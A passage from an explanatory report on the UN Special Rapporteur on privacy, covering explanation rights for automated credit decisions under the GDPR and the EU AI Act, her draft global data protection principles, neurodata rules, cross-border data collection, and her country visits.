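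The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In Lucía's case, the lender might say that it would have approved the loan if her file had not shown the debt.

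This largely reconciles "complete" with "simple". The Court asks for a concise and intelligible explanation, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation, although someone still has to check whether it matches.

Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The judgment does not bind lenders in Uruguay, but URCDP could take a similar approach when it sets criteria for automated assessments.

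Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the results of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike article 16 in Uruguay, article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

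Its timetable is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 appears to be one of them, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and article 86 is in another chapter. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk, so article 86 does not yet cover credit scoring.

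For now, a refused borrower in the EU has a stronger case under the GDPR and the 2025 judgment. That could also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

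## Global data rules, brain data and country visits, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Brian Nougrères asked states to legislate on AI but did not give them a model text. In July 2024 she wrote a text covering all of data protection, as a replacement for the 1990 UN Guidelines. She later drafted principles for a law on brain data and, in 2026, asked states for a treaty.

### A new text for the 1990 UN Guidelines

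Brian Nougrères considers the non-binding Guidelines important because governments have written them into national rules and judges have cited them. She wants to replace them because they predate the public internet, smartphones, social networks and cloud computing.

She looked for gaps by comparing the Guidelines with eight later documents, six of which she had already used in 2022. She found no mention in the Guidelines of transparency, confidentiality or a duty to demonstrate compliance. They give people no right to object, to move their data to another provider, to refuse purely automated decisions or to receive compensation. They also lack impact assessments and "privacy by design", building protection into a product from the start. This count is strict, because under the 1990 text, organisations should already publicise the purpose of a file or tell the person concerned, which is part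 of transparency.

Her draft has 24 principles, where the original has ten. The main additions are these:

- People could refuse significant decisions that a computer makes alone, with exceptions for contracts, national law and consent.
- An organisation would have to explain a decision to the person affected on request, and there would have to be an accountable human being who can have an automated decision reviewed.
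- Before any high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of sensitive data, the controller would assess the likely effects on people.
- Children's data would need extra security, and schools would teach the safe use of technology.
- Where the possible harm is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, organisations would have to hold back or take precautions.
- Regulators would have fixed terms, protection from dismissal, enough money and staff, and freedom from outside instructions.
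- States would protect people whose data a company collects from abroad.

Some of this goes further than her earlier work. The duty to explain covers any decision affecting a person, so Lucía could rely on it even if an employee had signed the letter refusing her loan. Organisations would also have to audit their compliance measures regularly, which her 2023 recommendations did not require. The rule on regulators could be uncomfortable for Uruguay, because URCDP is part of AGESIC.

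The draft would need more work before states could adopt it. Principle 5 bars organisations from recording data likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, including health data. But Principle 9 sets out how organisations should protect the same data, which assumes they hold it. A hospital could follow both only if national law gave it an exception.

The exceptions are also too narrow. Brian Nougrères kept the 1990 approach, under which states may make exceptions to the first five principles for reasons such as national security and public order. Most of her new duties come later in the list, so these exceptions do not cover them. Read literally, the transparency principle would require police to tell a suspect that they were collecting data about him. Governments would notice this quickly, though she probably did not intend it.

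No state appears to have proposed her text for adoption. In resolution 79/175, the UN General Assembly recalled the 1990 Guidelines and took note of the Special Rapporteur's reports, using the same wording as in 2022.

The proposal has had more effect in Ibero-America. In his 2026 study on revising the region's standards, Remolina Angarita cites it as one of three recent international proposals that show a need to modernise data protection rules. He describes it as a UN proposal, although it comes from one independent expert. His work has also influenced hers, since she took the idea of international collection of data from a book he published in 2015.

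### Brain data

The 2024 draft restricts the use of neurodata, which are data about the activity or structure of a person's nervous system. Organisations could process them only for health care or for research meant to relieve suffering or improve health, and could never use them to manipulate a person's thoughts.

In January 2025, Brian Nougrères devoted a report to neurotechnologies, which record, interpret, alter or interfere with brain activity. Invasive ones, such as implants, work from inside the brain, and non-invasive ones, such as headbands with sensors, work from outside the skull. *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (Brian Nougrères, 2025) defines neurodata as information that these technologies obtain from the central or peripheral nervous system.

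The two definitions are not quite consistent, because the first includes the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord but the second mentions only brain activity. A company selling a wristband that reads nerve signals in the forearm could argue that its product is not a neurotechnology and that the data are therefore not neurodata.

Brian Nougrères argues that neurodata should be treated as highly sensitive. Quoting the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, she writes that a brain identifies its owner as surely as a fingerprint does, and that neurodata can reveal predispositions the person does not know about. Some devices can also change brain activity. She accepts that the same technologies may help treat Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and depression, and says that knowing what people are thinking "is not possible for now".

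She proposes eight principles. A company that wanted to sell a headband to improve concentration would meet most of them in the following order:

1. Before designing the product, it assesses the risks to human rights, plans preventive measures and decides how to check that they work.
2. If the headband might cause serious and irreversible damage, it takes precautions even without scientific proof of the danger.
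3. Before recording anything, it obtains the buyer's free, informed, specific and express consent, which the buyer can later withdraw.
4. While it holds the data, it keeps them secure and can prove that it does.
5. It does not use the data to discriminate, for instance by helping an employer to reject anxious applicants.

The other principles concern human dignity, the status of neurodata as highly sensitive, and the state's duty to provide legal remedies and full reparation.

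These principles restrict purposes less than her 2024 draft, under which the company would have had to show that its headband served health care or health research. In 2025 she repeats that limit when she summarises her earlier work but does not include it among the new principles, so consent to a lawful and specific purpose could be enough. This leaves more room for harmless products but relies more on consent, which is weak protection when an employer or a school is asking. She calls for special measures for children, older people, people with disabilities and prisoners, but does not mention employees.

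In other cases the consent rule is too strict. She requires prior consent to collect any neurodata, with no exception for emergencies, so a hospital could not record the brain activity of an unconscious patient. A national law would surely add an exception.

A person also cannot withdraw consent once the company has irreversibly separated the data from anything that identifies them. If a brain is as recognisable as a fingerprint, removing the name may not be enough to separate the two. The exception is safe only if someone tests whether the remaining data still identify the person, and she does not say who should.

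She recommends that states pass specific laws, build her principles into them, promote ethical practice and educate the public. When she presented the report in March 2025, the UK Government (2025) replied that British law already gives the most sensitive information stronger protection, and that it would work with its regulator to consider whether neurodata need more. In resolution 58/6, the UN Human Rights Council noted her call to protect human rights in the design of neurotechnologies and the handling of neurodata, but neither the resolution nor the UK's reply commits a government to a new law.

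In a May 2025 keynote, Brian Nougrères asked for the highest level of protection for neurodata, according to Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*. That October she said that a model law, a text that countries can adapt and enact, was necessary, as reported in JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025). She had written in January that her principles were meant as the basis for one. JURIST noted that most countries have no law on the subject and that Chile was the first to pass one, in 2021.

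The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament already adopted a model law on neurorights in 2023, and Remolina Angarita includes a draft model law in his 2026 study. UNESCO has also adopted a recommendation that urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse in commerce and at work, according to *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Unlike a statement of ethics, a UN model law would provide wording that any parliament could enact, though parliaments would still have to want to use it.

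### Data collected from abroad

The last addition in the 2024 draft, international collection of data, became the subject of the report she presented to the Human Rights Council on 11 March 2026. It means gathering data directly from people in another country. Most rules on cross-border data deal with transfers, in which one organisation sends data it already holds to another abroad.

Amara lives in a country whose data protection law covers only organisations established there. Her clinic sends her test results to a laboratory abroad. This counts as a transfer, so the clinic must follow the rules on transfers, for example by signing a contract that obliges the laboratory to protect the data. The regulator can fine the clinic if it breaks these rules.

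The same week, Amara installs a free running app made by a foreign company with no office in her country. She enters her age and weight. The app records her routes, and its trackers collect her IP address and browsing history. These data also leave the country, but Amara is the only sender, and the rules on transfers put their duties on the sender. If the company sells her routes to an advertiser, her regulator has nobody within reach to inspect or fine. She would have to complain in the company's country, which may have no data protection law.

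Brian Nougrères recommended four remedies, according to MacPhail (2026), in *The Global Privacy Gap*, written for the Geneva International Centre for Justice, an organisation that supports her call for a treaty:

- a binding treaty that covers international collection
- national laws that apply to collectors abroad
- independent data protection authorities
- closer cooperation between those authorities

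The remedies depend on one another. If Amara's country extended its law to foreign companies, her regulator could find the app maker in breach, but it would still need help from the company's own country to enforce a fine. Regulators could cooperate to provide that help if both had enough power. A treaty could make the help compulsory, but countries with lax rules, which Brian Nougrères calls "data havens", have the least reason to sign.

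Governments were more willing to acknowledge the problem than to support the treaty. The European Union said the GDPR already applies outside its borders in certain cases. It wanted global standards that put users' privacy first while letting data flow, but did not say they should be set by treaty. The Dutch delegate described foreign collectors as "virtually present in our lives, but legally absent from our jurisdictions". According to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Interactive Dialogue*, the delegate welcomed the recommendations and asked how best to develop a treaty or update an existing standard.

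Estonia's ambassador, speaking for eight countries in the Nordic-Baltic States' *Interactive Dialogue with the SR on the right to privacy* (2026), pointed out that Convention 108 is already open to every state. This is a fair objection to negotiating a new treaty, which could take years and produce a text that is no stronger. But a country can have political reasons for not joining a European treaty. MacPhail reported that China and Ecuador wanted a new binding instrument.

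India (2026) raised the most specific reservations. It agreed that existing frameworks do not deal adequately with the difference between transfer and collection, and said its 2023 law covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in India. But it wanted any international framework to respect national sovereignty and the variety of legal systems, and not to burden developing countries disproportionately. A small app developer in a poorer country could find it very hard to follow dozens of foreign laws. Common rules would reduce that burden, but they would also limit each state's freedom to write its own, which India wants to keep.

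Many of the largest companies that collect data in this way are based in the United States, which is not among the speakers listed in the United Nations' *26th Meeting* (2026). A treaty without the United States would miss much of the collection that worries her. National laws that apply abroad look more practical for now, because the EU and India already have them without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

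In her closing remarks, Brian Nougrères repeated her call for stronger international standards, possibly including a treaty. She also said that better protection has to begin with education, because people often do not know what happens to their data.

### Country visits

Country visits let her see how laws work in offices, police stations and prisons, which she could not learn from comparing legal texts. She made four between December 2022 and April 2025.

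The first visit was to Lithuania, from 11 to 16 December 2022. She said that data protection in prisons needed particularly careful consideration, according to The Baltic Times' *UN expert calls on Lithuania to look at data protection in prisons* (2022). Prisoners cannot easily refuse to give information to their guards, so consent protects them very little. The government had welcomed the visit, saying it could lead to further progress. Adomėnas, representing the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, linked the country's interest in data protection to its experience of Soviet surveillance, according to the ministry's *The United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy is visiting*.

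She visited Mauritius from 27 November to 4 December 2023. She wrote in her UN report that she had asked for the invitation because Mauritius has a strict data protection system and was the first African country to ratify Convention 108. She hoped to find good practices that other African countries could adopt. At the Council in March 2026, Mauritius said its legislation was broadly in line with the GDPR.

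She visited Australia in August 2024. *Visit to Australia* (Brian Nougrères, 2025) went to the same Council session as her report on Mauritius.

She visited Mongolia from 8 to 14 April 2025. The country had a modern data protection law, in force since May 2022, and was quickly moving public services online. Its E-Mongolia platform offered more than 1,000 services, and 60% of the population had registered. In her end-of-visit statement, *Preliminary Observations* (United Nations, 2025), she welcomed the law but found its enforcement weak. Only the National Human Rights Commission oversaw the law, and it could issue directives but not remedies. She recommended a separate data protection authority with the power to make binding decisions and impose fines.

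She considered public awareness the most urgent problem. Officials told her that the law was working well, but she answered that a working law usually produces many complaints. Few complaints may mean that people do not know their rights. This is a sensible warning, although few complaints could also mean few violations. A survey of what Mongolians know about the law would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

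Mongolia had an extensive camera network in its cities and towns, and she wanted citizens to know how the authorities keep the footage and what else they might use it for. Officials told her that at least five laws could apply to the investigation of a single security breach. She called this "legislative pollution" and asked the government to consolidate the laws.

When Brian Nougrères presented the final report in March 2026, Mongolia's delegation supported her recommendations as useful guidance, according to MacPhail, and added that companies and individuals share the responsibility for protecting privacy. Funding will be the difficulty, because she found that Mongolia lacked the money to enforce privacy protections effectively, and a new authority would need staff, premises and technical experts.

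### Her term to 2027

In April 2024, the Human Rights Council renewed the post of Special Rapporteur through resolution 55/3, which did not cover Brian Nougrères's own appointment. Her first term ran until the end of July 2024, and she is now in her second.

While serving as Special Rapporteur, she has also taught on the Universidad de Montevideo's degree in data science for business since 2022, according to the 2024 conference profile *Ana Brian Nougrères*.

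She is due to leave the UN post at the end of July 2027. The Council will also have to decide that year whether to renew the post. If it follows the same timetable as it did when selecting her, applications to succeed her will close in April and the Council will appoint someone in July.
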